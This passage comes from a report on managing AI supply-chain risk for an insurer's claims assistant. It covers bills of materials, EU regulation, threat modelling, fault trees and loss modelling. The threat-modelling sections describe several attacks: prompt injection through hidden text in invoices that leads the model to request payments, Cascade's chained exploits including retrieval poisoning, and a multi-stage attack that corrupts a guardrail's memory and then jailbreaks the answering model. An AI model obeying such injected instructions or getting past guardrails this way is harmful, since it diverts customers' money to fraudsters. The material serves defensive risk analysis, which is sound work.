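Most of the differences were systematic, and many came from choices such as which kinds of dependency to include. The lock files also list packages that only developers use, so a tool that deliberately omits those will score low even if it finds everything in the finished product. When a project had no lock file, Syft and Trivy produced an empty list, which a reader could take to mean that the project has no dependencies.

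A system can also depend on tools that companies use only to build its software. A complete list of the LiteLLM package's contents would have left out Trivy, the scanner behind the March 2026 compromise, because Trivy ran only in the build system.

*A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared six bill-of-materials generators on 3,287 projects in C/C++, Java and Python. The tools' average agreement on packages was only 8% to 13%, depending on the language, and fewer than 20% of the licences they reported were accurate. The researchers repeated the test a year later with newer versions and found the same basic problems. Some tools' results also differed greatly from those of their earlier versions. If an insurer compares this year's bill of materials with last year's, the differences may therefore come from the generator rather than the software.

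Much of the information is missing for AI models. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) used OWASP's generator to produce CycloneDX documents for 97,940 public Hugging Face models, each with more than 100 downloads. The documents' average completeness score was 54 out of 100.

| Information | Documents that included it |
|---|---|
| Model name and version | 100% |
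| Licence | 73% |
| Datasets | 39% |
| Technical limitations | 17% |
| Safety-risk assessment | 10% |
| Meaningful description | 0.2% |

The score is generous in that 20 of its 100 points are for basic fields, such as the format's name and the document's serial number, which every document had. Almost every document also had a description, but only 211 descriptions contained more than placeholder text.

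Other results may understate how much the models' publishers disclosed. Seven fields, including intended use and ethical considerations, were empty in all 97,940 documents. Many model pages describe intended uses, so the generator probably failed to extract them, a possibility Erfan and colleagues acknowledge. They also measured whether information was present but did not check whether it was true.

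### What a bill of materials misses

A scan of the insurer's code would find the software library that sends requests to company P, and perhaps the model's name. It would not find the serving software, chips or hidden instructions behind that name. It might find the guardrail vendor's address, but not cloud B. CycloneDX can record these facts, but someone has to get them from the supplier and enter them.

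A tool's description influences what the model does, so *MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026) proposes recording the names, descriptions and parameters of each server's tools along with the installed software. But this bill of materials won't show later changes to a live server.

*AgentRiskBOM* (2026) argues that existing formats also have weak or no fields for what an agent is allowed to do. Chu proposes an "Agent Bill of Materials" that would add an agent's standing instructions, initial memory contents and connected tool servers, but so far this is a conceptual specification.

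### What official and industry guidance recommends

The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) published guidance on AI supply chains in October 2025 with agencies from seven other countries, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan, and updated it in March 2026. The agencies advise organisations to identify subcontractors as well as direct suppliers, and to require bills of materials for software and AI. They also recommend keeping a registry of tested and approved model versions, and making sure suppliers report vulnerabilities and incidents when they discover them. The agencies leave each organisation to decide which measures come first.

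A registry works well for a model that the insurer runs itself, but for company P's model it can record only a dated name.

The Coalition for Secure AI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025) gives a more detailed list of what to document. It includes each filter's version and settings, the retrieval method, how a database separates its customers' data, any caches, and every tool the model can reach. It also includes embedding models, which turn text into vectors. The insurer runs one inside its application and could easily overlook it. If an engineer replaced that model without converting the stored policy passages again, the database would compare incompatible vectors and return the wrong passages.

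### Questionnaires, audit reports and contracts

How far customers can follow such advice depends on what their suppliers will tell them. Many use a questionnaire to ask, for example, whether a supplier encrypts data, tests its backups and limits employees' access, but they rarely have a way to check the answers. In *The hidden fragility of AI supply chains*, Gözüküçük-Ugurlu, who works for the consulting firm Protiviti, argues that most checks on vendors rely on declarations and good faith. The paper gives no incident figures, and Gözüküçük-Ugurlu acknowledges that auditing every vendor in depth would be costly and impractical.

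Even a supplier's true answers can mislead. In early October 2026, LiteLLM could have told its customers that it signed its images, used short-lived publishing credentials and required two people for a release. It then published malware despite all three measures. A more relevant question would have been whether it had revoked every exposed key, but its staff might well have answered yes.

One case can't show how well questionnaires predict incidents. Researchers would need answers from many suppliers, collected before anyone knew which of them would have incidents, and a reliable count of the incidents that followed. That count would be difficult to get because suppliers with good monitoring detect more of their own incidents and could therefore look worse than suppliers with poor monitoring.

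Audit reports add an outsider's judgement. In a SOC 2 report, which is common among cloud suppliers, an accounting firm gives its opinion on a company's controls. A type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a particular date, while a type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period of months. The insurer should check which services and dates the report covers. It should also check how the auditor treated sub-suppliers, because the auditor can leave their controls out of the tests (the carve-out method). The guardrail vendor's report might therefore show that the vendor depends on a cloud host but provide no evidence about that host's security.

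A contract can require the supplier to keep its answers current. The Australian agencies suggest terms on audit rights, continuity of service, where data is stored and whether the supplier may train models on it. For the guardrail, the insurer would also want these:

- The vendor names every company that can stop the service or see the data, and gives notice before adding one.
- The vendor announces model updates in advance, so that the insurer can test them.
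- The vendor reports incidents within a day, including those at its own suppliers.
- The vendor keeps its logs for a year and shares the relevant ones after an incident.

A small insurer may get these terms from a specialist vendor but is unlikely to get them from a large cloud company with standard contracts. Compensation terms also tend to be weak. If the guardrail costs €5,000 a month and the contract provides for a 10% refund after a bad outage, the insurer receives €500 regardless of how many storm claims it failed to answer.

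### The EU's register of suppliers

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required most financial firms, including insurers, to do some of this record-keeping since January 2025. The Central Bank of Ireland's *Reporting Registers of Information* explains that Article 28(3) requires each firm to keep a register of all its contracts for information and communications technology (ICT) services. Firms submit the register to their regulator at least once a year, according to Vixio's *Regulatory Reporting*.

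The register's templates give each supplier a rank, with lower numbers for suppliers closer to the firm. Cloud B would have rank 1 as host of the backup model and rank 2 as a subcontractor of the guardrail vendor. A search for its name would reveal both roles.

That works only if the insurer lists the second role. DORA's templates require the insurer to list subcontractors only where they effectively underpin services for a critical or important function. If the insurer decides that its claims assistant doesn't support such a function, it can leave out the vendor's use of cloud B. DORA also requires contracts to state where the supplier and its subcontractors provide the service, but a region or country is enough, so a contract could say "Germany" without identifying the cloud.

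The registers have had quality problems. In a 2024 trial with almost 1,000 firms, only 6.5% of registers passed all 116 data checks, according to CMS's *EBA/EIOPA/ESMA* (2024). Half of the rest failed fewer than five checks, so many of the errors may have been minor. The European Banking Authority added another data review for the 2026 submissions. Such reviews can find a missing company number, but they can't find a sub-supplier that nobody reported.

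Regulators use the registers to look for suppliers that many firms depend on. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) describes how the authorities combined the register data with assessments of each supplier's systemic importance and how easily firms could replace it. TLT's *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA* reports that they designated 19 critical providers on 18 November 2025, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft. Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025) lists the categories of provider as clouds, data centres, networks and financial technology. These do not include AI model developers as such, although Google and Microsoft also sell models.

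Supervision was due to start in 2026 with about 30 supervisors, who can carry out on-site inspections, according to PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers*. Financial firms remain responsible for their own risks, so even if cloud B is on the list, the insurer still has to find out that its guardrail runs there.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments to DORA as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. The amendments mainly concern incident reporting, which would go through a single EU entry point. The package was still a proposal when the European Central Bank (2026) gave its opinion on 10 March 2026.

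### Duties under the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's AI Act regulates the relationship between suppliers more directly, but mainly for high-risk systems. Under Article 25, the provider of such a system and the companies that supply its components must agree in writing on the information, technical access and help the provider needs to comply. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. In insurance, the high-risk list covers risk assessment and pricing for people's life and health insurance, so a home insurer's claims assistant would probably fall outside it.

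The Act originally set these duties to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them. For listed uses such as insurance pricing, they would start by 2 December 2027 at the latest. In June 2026, Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) still described the Act's transparency obligations as binding "once in effect". A company that expects to rely on Article 25 should confirm the current start date.

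The insurer can get some information under a different part of the Act. Since August 2025, companies that release new general-purpose models in the EU have had to give documentation to businesses that build systems with those models. The documentation covers the model's capabilities and limits but doesn't have to name the clouds the model runs on.

From December 2027, the Cyber Resilience Act will also require software manufacturers to produce an SBOM, as Prado and colleagues note. The SBOM need only list top-level dependencies, and manufacturers don't have to publish it. If a supplier's software used LiteLLM through another package, an SBOM that met only this minimum might not mention LiteLLM.

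### Where evidence and responsibility get lost

Suppose that six weeks after making a claim, a customer complains that the assistant sent the money to a stranger. The document company could have shown whether the invoice contained a hidden instruction, but it deletes files after 30 days. Company P has a record of which servers handled the request but doesn't share it with customers. The payments company has the account number and a valid request from the insurer, but no claim number. The insurer's gateway recorded which model answered but, to protect personal data, did not keep the prompt.

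Matching the remaining records by time can leave several possible calls for each record. If the application makes three model calls a second and the companies' clocks differ by up to two seconds in either direction, about 12 calls fall within the four-second window. A shared identifier avoids this ambiguity. The application creates a random number for each claim and sends it with every request, and each provider stores it in its log.

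The insurer should also keep its own copy of what it sends and receives at each trust boundary, including the retrieved passages and tool requests. These copies will contain personal data and perhaps stray passwords, so they need strict access limits and a deletion date. If the insurer can't keep a file, it can keep the file's fingerprint instead. It can then check whether an invoice the customer later produces is the same one.

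Each company may be able to prove that its own part worked correctly. The Coalition for Secure AI warns that having many companies involved makes it hard to tell who is responsible for a failure. Plexal and GCSCC use the term "grey zones" for areas where control is divided or unclear, such as when organisations share data or models without managing the risks jointly. In the payment case, the insurer has to deal with the customer whichever supplier was at fault, so it needs to decide beforehand who can suspend payments and who contacts each supplier.

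Official incident reports fill only part of the gap. EU financial firms reported 3,383 major ICT incidents in 2025, or about one for every five or six firms, according to ESMA's *ESAs publish the first report on DORA major ICT-related incidents* (2026). PayTechLaw's *Digital Resilience in Reality* reports that failures involving third parties caused almost a third of them. Third parties here include other financial firms and companies' internal providers. Pillsbury notes that reporting practices differ across the EU. The rules cover only major incidents, so a fault that worsens a small share of a model's answers, as Anthropic's routing error did at first, would probably not qualify.

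Firms send these reports to regulators, not to other customers of the same supplier. The insurer therefore depends on cloud B to tell the guardrail vendor about a problem, and on the vendor to pass the news on. If each company passes on 80% of relevant incidents, the insurer learns of 64% of them, and another company in between would reduce that to 51%. Now that its table shows where the guardrail runs, the insurer can subscribe to cloud B's incident notices directly.

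## Mapping attack paths and combinations of failures

Once the insurer has finished its dependency table, it can work out how attackers or faults could cause harm through those dependencies. Security specialists usually start from a diagram of the system and look for what an attacker could do at each point, while safety engineers usually start from an accident and look for the failures that could cause it. The insurer needs both analyses for its claims assistant, because a wrong payment can come from fraud or from an honest mistake.

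### STRIDE at two trust boundaries

Threat modelling is a systematic search for ways someone could misuse a system. The analyst first draws a data-flow diagram, which shows outside parties, programs and data stores, with arrows for the data moving between them. A dashed line marks each trust boundary. The insurer's diagram has seven trust boundaries, six on connections to other companies and one on the connection from customers to the application.

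At each boundary, the analyst considers six kinds of threat. Their initials spell STRIDE, the name of a method that Microsoft developed in the late 1990s. The table applies it to two of the insurer's boundaries.

| Threat | Document reader to application | Application to payments server |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing: pretending to be someone else | A look-alike server returns a false transcript | A thief with a stolen credential requests payments as the insurer |
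| Tampering: changing data | An employee of the document company raises the amount on an invoice | Malware in the application changes an account number |
| Repudiation: denying an action | The document company has deleted the file, so nobody can prove what it contained | The insurer can't show which claim a payment request belonged to |
| Information disclosure | The reader's logs keep customers' names and addresses | Error messages reveal bank details |
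| Denial of service | One enormous file keeps the reader busy for hours | False requests use up the daily payment limit |
| Elevation of privilege: gaining extra powers | Hidden text in an invoice makes the model request a payment | A credential meant for small claims also lets its holder raise the limit |

Controls can create new threats. A daily limit on the payments credential caps the loss from a theft, but an attacker could use up the limit to leave genuine claimants unpaid. The categories also overlap, and some analysts would class the hidden text as tampering. The label matters little as long as the threat is on the list and someone at the insurer is responsible for it.

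Six threats at seven boundaries make 42 combinations, more than a small team can study in depth. RAND's list of common failure points can help the insurer decide where to begin. It includes two that fit the payments boundary: internal tools that trust commands from a model, and model outputs that go into another system without a check.

The diagram shows only where data moves. It has no arrow between the backup model and the guardrail because they exchange no data, even though both run on cloud B. The analyst also needs the dependency table to find shared causes of failure like this one.

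### What ATLAS, OWASP and MAESTRO add

STRIDE is older than language models, and an analyst who uses only its six categories may overlook attacks specific to AI. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of such attacks. ATLAS groups techniques by the attacker's goal at each stage, such as getting into a system or stealing data, and includes case studies. The insurer's analyst could look up prompt injection there, see what attackers have combined it with, and read about countermeasures.

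OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications, from December 2025, is a shorter list for systems that take actions. Its entries include hijacked goals, misused tools, poisoned memory and people who trust an agent too readily. The last entry might lead the insurer to consider employees who approve a payment because the assistant's explanation sounds convincing, a threat that has no obvious place in STRIDE.

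MAESTRO, a method that the Cloud Security Alliance published in 2025, divides an agent system into seven layers, including the model, its data, its infrastructure and its monitoring. The analyst looks for threats within each layer and then for threats that cross between layers. The monitoring layer would be useful to the insurer because the insurer's table of eight components leaves out logs. An intruder who can delete the gateway's logs can hide a changed account number.

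None of the three estimates how likely an attack on a particular system is.

### Attack graphs

Analysts also build attack graphs, which show how an attacker could combine threats that a list presents separately. Each step in the graph records what the attacker needs and what the attacker gains. A program starts with the attacker's initial access and keeps adding the gains from each step whose conditions are met. The insurer followed credentials in a similar way to find the gateway's blast radius, but an attack graph also includes tricks and software flaws. If the attacker's goal is among the gains, the program traces the steps backwards to find each chain that leads to it.

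Suppose an attacker has a customer's login and the email address of a gateway administrator, and wants the insurer to pay a false account.

| Step | What the attacker needs | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| Upload an invoice with hidden instructions | Customer's login | Influence over the model |
| Make the model request a payment | Influence over the model | A false payment request |
| Trick the administrator into revealing a password | Administrator's email address | Control of the gateway |
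| Alter a genuine payment request | Control of the gateway | A false payment request |
| Let the application forward the request | A false payment request | Money in the false account |

The program would find two chains, one through the invoice and one through the administrator. Better invoice screening would block only the first. Both chains end with the application forwarding a false request, so an account check at that point would block both.

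Large graphs contain too many chains to study one by one. An attack with five stages and ten options at each has 100,000 possible chains but only 50 steps, so analysts do better to look for steps that many chains share.

Mistakes also multiply along a chain. If 90% of the steps in a graph would really work, only about 66% of its four-step chains will, and the rest are false leads. Coverage suffers in the same way. If the graph includes 80% of the steps that attackers could use, it will contain only about 41% of the real four-step chains. (Both figures assume that the mistakes are independent.)

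### How Cascade searches for chains

Cascade, whose classification of attacks helped to describe the insurer's attack surface, is also a search program. Its inputs are a description of the AI system, the attacker's goal and the attacker's access. It then draws on its library of known weaknesses in three steps:

1. A language model proposes a sequence of general types of weakness, such as a code injection followed by a jailbreak.
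2. The program picks specific weaknesses that fit the system's components and tests them. When one fails, it tries others.
3. It tests whole chains on the running system and compares their success rates. It stops when a chain works or time runs out.

Each search covers one goal and one level of access. With Cascade's five security properties and three levels of access, the insurer would need 15 searches to cover every combination, and more if it wanted several chains for each.

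An attacker may be able to do more than their initial access suggests. Cascade found a flaw in LangChain, a popular framework for building AI applications, that lets a user's prompt run commands on a database. Someone who can only send questions could therefore plant false passages for the model to retrieve later. An analyst who assumed that only the insurer's staff could change its policy documents would have missed this attack path.

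Banerjee and colleagues also built a longer attack on a system with three models: one that rewrites users' questions, a guardrail, and one that writes the answers. The attacker crashes the rewriting model, which the system skips when it isn't working. The attacker then corrupts the guardrail's memory so that it overlooks a harmful request, and uses a jailbreak on the model that answers. For one version of the attack, the researchers calculated the chance of success as

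0.973 × 0.82 × 0.82 = 65%

The first number is the chance of corrupting the memory, taken from earlier hardware research. The second is the share of harmful requests that got past the corrupted guardrail, and the third is the jailbreak's success rate. Across all versions, the result ranged from 57% to 77%.

These percentages leave out the chance of crashing the rewriting model. They also apply only to an attacker who knows the system's design and already runs programs on the same physical machine as the guardrail, which may be the hardest part. They give little indication of how often such an attack would happen.

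Testing chains on the running system removes many false leads, though the insurer would need its providers' permission to attack their services. Coverage is harder to improve. Cascade can combine only the weaknesses in its library, so a search that finds nothing doesn't prove that the system is safe.

### A fault tree for a wrong payment

A fault tree works backwards from an unwanted event to its causes. Causes under an OR gate can each produce the event alone, while causes under an AND gate must all occur.

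Suppose the insurer has added two safeguards. Company Q's model checks every decision about cover, and a separate program compares the destination account with the one in the policy record. The assistant can then make a wrong payment in three ways:

- The claim isn't covered, but the primary model approves it AND the checking model agrees.
- A false request names the wrong account AND the account check misses it. The request can come from a hidden instruction OR from an intruder in the gateway.
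- The payments company sends a correct payment to the wrong place.

With a letter for each basic failure, the tree is

Wrong payment = (A AND B) OR ((C OR D) AND E) OR F

| Basic failure | Illustrative chance per claim |
|---|---|
| A: the primary model approves a claim that isn't covered | 2% |
| B: the checking model makes the same mistake | 2% |
| C: a hidden instruction inserts a false account | 0.1% |
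| D: an intruder in the gateway inserts a false account | 0.01% |
| E: the account check misses a false account | 1% |
| F: the payments company misdirects a correct payment | 0.001% |

A cut set is a combination of failures that causes the event. It is minimal if every failure in it is necessary. The analyst finds the minimal cut sets by multiplying out the brackets and deleting any combination that contains a smaller one. This tree has four minimal cut sets: A with B, C with E, D with E, and F alone.

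If the failures are independent, the chance of each cut set is the product of its members' chances.

| Minimal cut set | Wrong payments per 100,000 claims |
|---|---|
| A and B | 40 |
| C and E | 1 |
| D and E | 0.1 |
| F | 1 |
| Total | About 42 |

Engineers often look first for cut sets with one member, because that failure alone can cause the accident. Here the only one, F, is so rare that it adds much less to the probability of an accident than the two models that are each wrong 2% of the time.

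A tree includes only the causes that its author thought of. This one omits the double payment that can follow a timeout. It also treats every claim separately, so it can't show that one stolen password might affect thousands of them.

### Adding a shared cause

Suppose that for 0.2% of claims, the retrieval database gives both models an out-of-date policy that makes an uncovered claim look covered, and both accept the claim. Call this failure S. Each model is still wrong on 2% of claims in total, so its other mistakes, A′ or B′, affect 1.8%. This is the beta-factor model with β = 0.1.

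In the tree, A becomes "S OR A′" and B becomes "S OR B′". Multiplying out (S OR A′) AND (S OR B′) gives S, S with A′, S with B′, and A′ with B′. The analyst deletes S with A′ and S with B′ because S alone is enough. The pair of models now has a cut set with one member, S.

| Minimal cut set | Wrong payments per 100,000 claims |
|---|---|
| S | 200 |
| A′ and B′ | 32 |
| The three sets that don't involve model mistakes | 2 |
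| Total | About 235 |

Wrong payments rise more than fivefold, although neither model has become less accurate. A third model that read the same passages would remove most of the 32 but none of the 200.

### From a tree to a range of losses

An average number of wrong payments doesn't tell the insurer how much money to set aside for a bad year. For that, analysts use Monte Carlo simulation, which plays out many imaginary years with random numbers:

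1. The program draws which basic failures happen in one year and how many claims each affects.
2. It uses the tree to work out which claims end in a wrong payment.
3. It draws an amount for each wrong payment and adds them up.
4. It repeats this thousands of times and sorts the yearly totals.

The loss that only 1% of the simulated years exceed is called the 1-in-100-year loss.

Suppose the insurer handles 100,000 claims a year and each wrong payment costs €800. The expected loss is about €188,000 a year. If out-of-date policies turn up at random, losses in most years will be close to that figure. But a failed update is more likely to leave many old policies in the database at once. Suppose this happens in one year out of ten and affects 2,000 claims. The average is still 200 affected claims a year. In nine years out of ten, however, the insurer makes about 34 wrong payments and loses about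 €28,000, and in the tenth it makes more than 2,000 and loses about €1.6 million.

Estimating rare outcomes also requires enough simulated runs. *Insurability of Correlated Ontological Failure* (2026) proposes a loss model for medical AI that allows for correlation between sites, and draws on a simulation with 1,000 artificial patients and 100 runs. An estimate of a 1-in-100 outcome would depend on one or two of those runs. More runs would fix that, but they would not correct a wrong assumption about how sites are correlated.

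### When many firms share a provider

Losses can cluster across a whole industry in the same way. Suppose each of 100 insurers has a 2% chance of a serious model failure in a given year. If the failures are independent, they affect an average of two insurers a year, and ten or more in only about one year in 29,000. If all 100 depend on one model that fails for everyone, the average is still two, but a failure affects all of them in one year out of 50.

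*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) develops this idea mathematically, with illustrative parameters. It concludes that backups, detection and reversible actions can control separate faults, but only structural prevention lowers the shared part of the risk. *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (2026) points out that an insurer that switches vendors may keep the same exposure, because both vendors' services may use the same underlying model.

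Dependence on third-party AI is already considerable. A Bank of England and Financial Conduct Authority survey found it in 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) puts three companies' share of model deployments at over 80%.

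Companies that insure against AI failures use the term accumulation risk for the possibility that one event will produce claims from many customers at once. Trout and colleagues report that these insurers currently limit the risk by excluding large outages at model providers and capping cover at tens of millions of dollars. They urge risk-modelling firms and public authorities to start developing formal AI scenarios with estimates of 1-in-100-year losses. Many of the report's contributors work for insurers, brokers or AI companies, which would benefit from a larger market for such cover.

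Cloud outages have been modelled for longer. Verisk's *Failure of a top cloud service provider could cost US economy* describes a 2018 exercise that assumed a cyber incident takes a leading cloud provider offline in the United States for three to six days.

| Result | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Total economic loss | $15 billion (95% interval: $11 billion to $19 billion) |
| Loss covered by insurance | Up to $3 billion |
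| Share of economic loss outside the 1,000 largest companies | 63% |
| Loss in manufacturing | Up to $8.5 billion |
| Loss in wholesale and retail trade | Up to $3.5 billion |

At least four-fifths of the loss would therefore be uninsured, either because companies lacked suitable insurance or because their policies did not cover it. Claims Journal's *Catastrophe Scenarios Highlight Need to Better Understand Cyber Risk* (2019) reports that a study a year later estimated the insured loss from a long outage at a leading cloud provider at $14.3 billion, nearly five times Verisk's upper figure. Both estimates could be right, because the studies may have assumed different outage lengths and different amounts of insurance.

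Small changes in the assumptions can have large effects because policies usually pay only after a waiting period. Suppose 1,000 companies use a model that fails, half have a working backup, and each of the others loses €5,000 an hour. If insurance pays for losses after the first eight hours, then

Insured loss = 500 × €5,000 × (hours of outage − 8)

Doubling the length of an outage from 10 to 20 hours raises insurers' losses sixfold, from €5 million to €30 million. If the backups became overloaded and none worked, both losses would double.

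The failure at Amazon's cloud division in October 2025 gave modellers a real event to estimate. Four days later, the risk-analysis firm CyberCube put insured losses between $38 million and $581 million (Jain, 2025, *CyberCube estimates preliminary AWS outage loss range of $38-581m*). It soon said that the total was likely to be near the bottom of that range, at about $40 million (Insurance Journal, 2025, *CyberCube*), although the outage had affected nearly 70,000 organisations. CyberCube's highest estimate was 15 times its lowest, even though it knew which provider had failed and for how long. The much narrower interval around Verisk's $15 billion presumably reflects only the uncertainty within its model, not the chance that the model is wrong.

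An AI provider can also cause losses without going offline, for example by releasing an update that makes every customer's model worse. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) argues that such a failure is hard to price because it has no outside trigger and no obvious scale of severity. Modellers can relate hurricane damage to wind speed, but they have no similar measure for an AI model that starts to misread policy exclusions.

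The Bank of England will include threats associated with advanced AI in its 2027 operational resilience stress test, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). The announcement emphasises sophisticated cyber incidents and the disruption they cause, so the test may not cover an ordinary fault at a shared model provider. The Bank has also discussed AI as a subject for its next system-wide exercise, which would examine how firms' reactions affect one another. Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026) reports that the Bank had made no decision by October. One concern is that AI trading agents could all respond to a market shock in the same way and make it worse.

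### Whether analysts find the same threats

There is little evidence on this, and most of it compares methods rather than people. *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (2019) describes a case study in the car industry in which one team used STRIDE and another used eSTRIDE, a variant meant to identify fewer unimportant threats.

| | STRIDE team | eSTRIDE team |
|---|---|---|
| Threats documented | 27 | 13 |
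| Judged correct | 12 | 13 |
| Judged incorrect | 0 | 0 |
| Too vague to judge | 15 | 0 |
| Correct and high-priority | 4 | 8 |

The two teams had four high-priority threats in common, so the STRIDE team missed half of the eight that the other team found. Only one team used each method, so the difference could come from the people rather than the methods. But more than half of the longer list was too vague to use, which is a good reason not to judge a threat model by its length.

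Controlled experiments haven't found a clearly better method. *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (Mbaka and Tuma, 2022) compared teams that examined each element of a diagram with teams that examined each interaction between elements. The interaction teams did better, but the differences in productivity and precision were not statistically significant, according to *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* (2024).

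The insurer can estimate how many threats its own analysts have missed by asking two of them to list threats separately. Suppose one lists 20, the other lists 15, and ten appear on both lists. The second analyst found half of the first one's threats. If that analyst also found half of all threats, there are 30, and the two lists together contain 25 and miss five. Ecologists estimate fish populations in much the same way. The true number of threats is probably higher, because both analysts are likely to notice the obvious ones and overlook the obscure ones.

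### How poor the probabilities are

Estimates of how often these threats lead to losses are weaker still. The Lloyd's Market Association, which represents insurers in the Lloyd's of London market, surveyed its members in 2025 because it had no underwriting or claims data on AI. The survey offered 65 scenarios and received 144 responses, 94% of them from underwriters. No scenario drew more than 19 responses, and the association analysed only the four that drew the most.

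One of the four was a business interruption caused by an AI malfunction. On average, respondents rated its plausibility at 3.42 out of 5 and the size of the loss at 2.87. They disagreed widely about the loss. More than a third expected it to be about 15% of the policy limit, while a quarter thought it might reach the full limit. Many respondents said the questions were hard to answer because they knew little about how their customers used AI.

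An automated scan from outside can show that a customer uses Claude but can't easily show what for, as Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum explain in *AI Catastrophe Risk*. The use matters because an outage that stops a company's marketing team from drafting emails costs much less than one that stops its claims payments. All three work for CyberCube, which sells this kind of analysis, so they have little reason to exaggerate its limits.

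### Ranking remedies with uncertain numbers

The insurer can still use its fault tree to decide what to fix first. Suppose it is considering three remedies for the version of the tree that includes the shared cause.

| Remedy | Wrong payments avoided per 100,000 claims |
|---|---|
| Code that checks each policy's date and catches 90% of the out-of-date ones | 180 |
| A checking model that makes half as many separate mistakes | 16 |
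| A second, independent account check that also misses 1% of false accounts | 1 |

If all the probabilities in the tree are three times too low, the expected number of wrong payments rises from 235 to about 905. If they are three times too high, it falls to about 71. The highest total is nearly 13 times the lowest, but the remedies rank in the same order in both cases.

The ranking also holds if the most important number, the frequency of out-of-date policies, is much lower than assumed. If these policies were eight times rarer, the date check would prevent about 22 wrong payments and the better checking model about 20. The estimate would have to be too high by roughly a factor of nine before the insurer chose the wrong remedy. When the estimated benefits of two remedies are closer than these, the ranking is much less dependable, and the cheaper remedy is usually the sensible choice.

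Attackers can change the ranking of remedies in a way that ordinary faults don't. The tree gives the account check a fixed 1% chance of missing a false account, but a fraudster who finds a way around the check can get past it every time and will keep doing so. If such attempts made up 1% of claims, they would add 1,000 wrong payments per 100,000 claims, and the second account check would go from the least valuable remedy to the most valuable. The tree can't show whether the check can be evaded this way, so the insurer needs someone to try to get past it.

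## Testing the assembled system

Testers trying to get past the account check need to attack the whole assistant, because a false payment request can start in several places. Most suppliers test only their own components. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) argues that these tests miss effects that build up as components interact.

### Safe parts, unsafe combinations

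Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution*, measured how often updates that are safe separately become unsafe together. They studied agents that automatically update their own memory, instructions and tools. For each pair of updates, they ran the agent with neither, with each one alone, and with both. They kept a pair only if the agent stayed safe and useful with neither update and with each one alone. They then did the same for groups of three, keeping a group only if each update alone and each pair in it was safe.

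| Test environment | Unsafe pairs | Unsafe groups of three |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (banking tasks) | 22 of 157 (14.0%) | 15 of 138 (10.9%) |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 2 of 11 (18.2%) | Not tested |
| Agent Security Bench | 19 of 1,243 (1.5%) | 3 of 578 (0.5%) |

For example, one update might add Bob to the people allowed to access the company's bank accounts, and another might add a new account. Bob can access the new account only if both updates are made.

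The study used one model, Qwen3-32B, and the rates vary too much between environments to predict the insurer's. Still, ordinary updates were enough to cause the failures without an attacker. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, since ten pending changes form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three.

Component tests can still be informative. *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems* (2026) describes a filter that caught 95.4% of malicious requests when tested alone and 96.0% inside a complete system. The filter wrongly blocked 12.3% of harmless requests alone and 16.0% in the system. The system test included only 50 harmless requests, so the true rate in the system could be from 7% to 29%.

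Adding a retrieval database can greatly change a model's behaviour. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) tested five open models on harmful questions, with and without Wikipedia articles that contained the answers. Qwen 2.5 answered 15.9% of the questions accurately without the articles and 82.9% with them. It ranked third for safety without the articles and last with them, while Phi-4 ranked first in both tests.

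A supplier's test results would be more useful if the supplier also stated its assumptions about the rest of the system. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) recommends that AI developers state the conditions of use under which a safety claim holds and what the customer must do to keep it true.

### Causing failures on purpose

Fault injection means deliberately causing failures to see how a system responds. Netflix made the practice well known with Chaos Monkey, a program that shut down the company's servers at random. *Assessing and Enhancing the Robustness of LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems Through Chaos Engineering*, a research plan from May 2025, called the approach largely unexplored for systems of several language models. Researchers have since published many fault-injection experiments on such systems.

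The insurer can test how the assistant handles supplier failures without asking the suppliers to cause them. It can build a test copy of the assistant, with invented customers and a payments account that moves no real money. It then places a small program between the application and each supplier to block, delay or alter messages.

| Fault | Tasks completed | Wrong actions | Time to recover | Safety checks |
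|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut off cloud B | Claims settled without the backup model and guardrail | Customers see unchecked answers | From reconnection to normal service | Does the assistant follow the insurer's rule for unchecked answers? |
| Delay the payments server by a minute | Claims paid exactly once | Double payments, or customers told of payments that never happened | Until the waiting payments clear | Does the account check run again on each retry? |
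| Return only half of each invoice | Claims paid correctly or passed to staff | Payments based on the half that arrived | Until staff have corrected every affected claim | Does the code that compares totals stop the payment? |
| Withdraw the retrieval database's key | Questions answered correctly or passed to staff | Answers about cover without the policy wording | From issuing a new key to normal service | Does the assistant refuse to approve claims without a policy? |

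Withdrawing the key also rehearses what the insurer would have to do after a theft of credentials.

Each test needs a comparison run with the extra program in place but no fault, to show whether the program itself causes problems. The insurer must also confirm that each fault occurred. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), two kinds of fault targeted a particular tool, and they took effect in only 71% and 74% of trials because the agents didn't always call that tool. Counting the trials where the fault never took effect would have made the agents look more robust than they were.

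### What fault experiments have found

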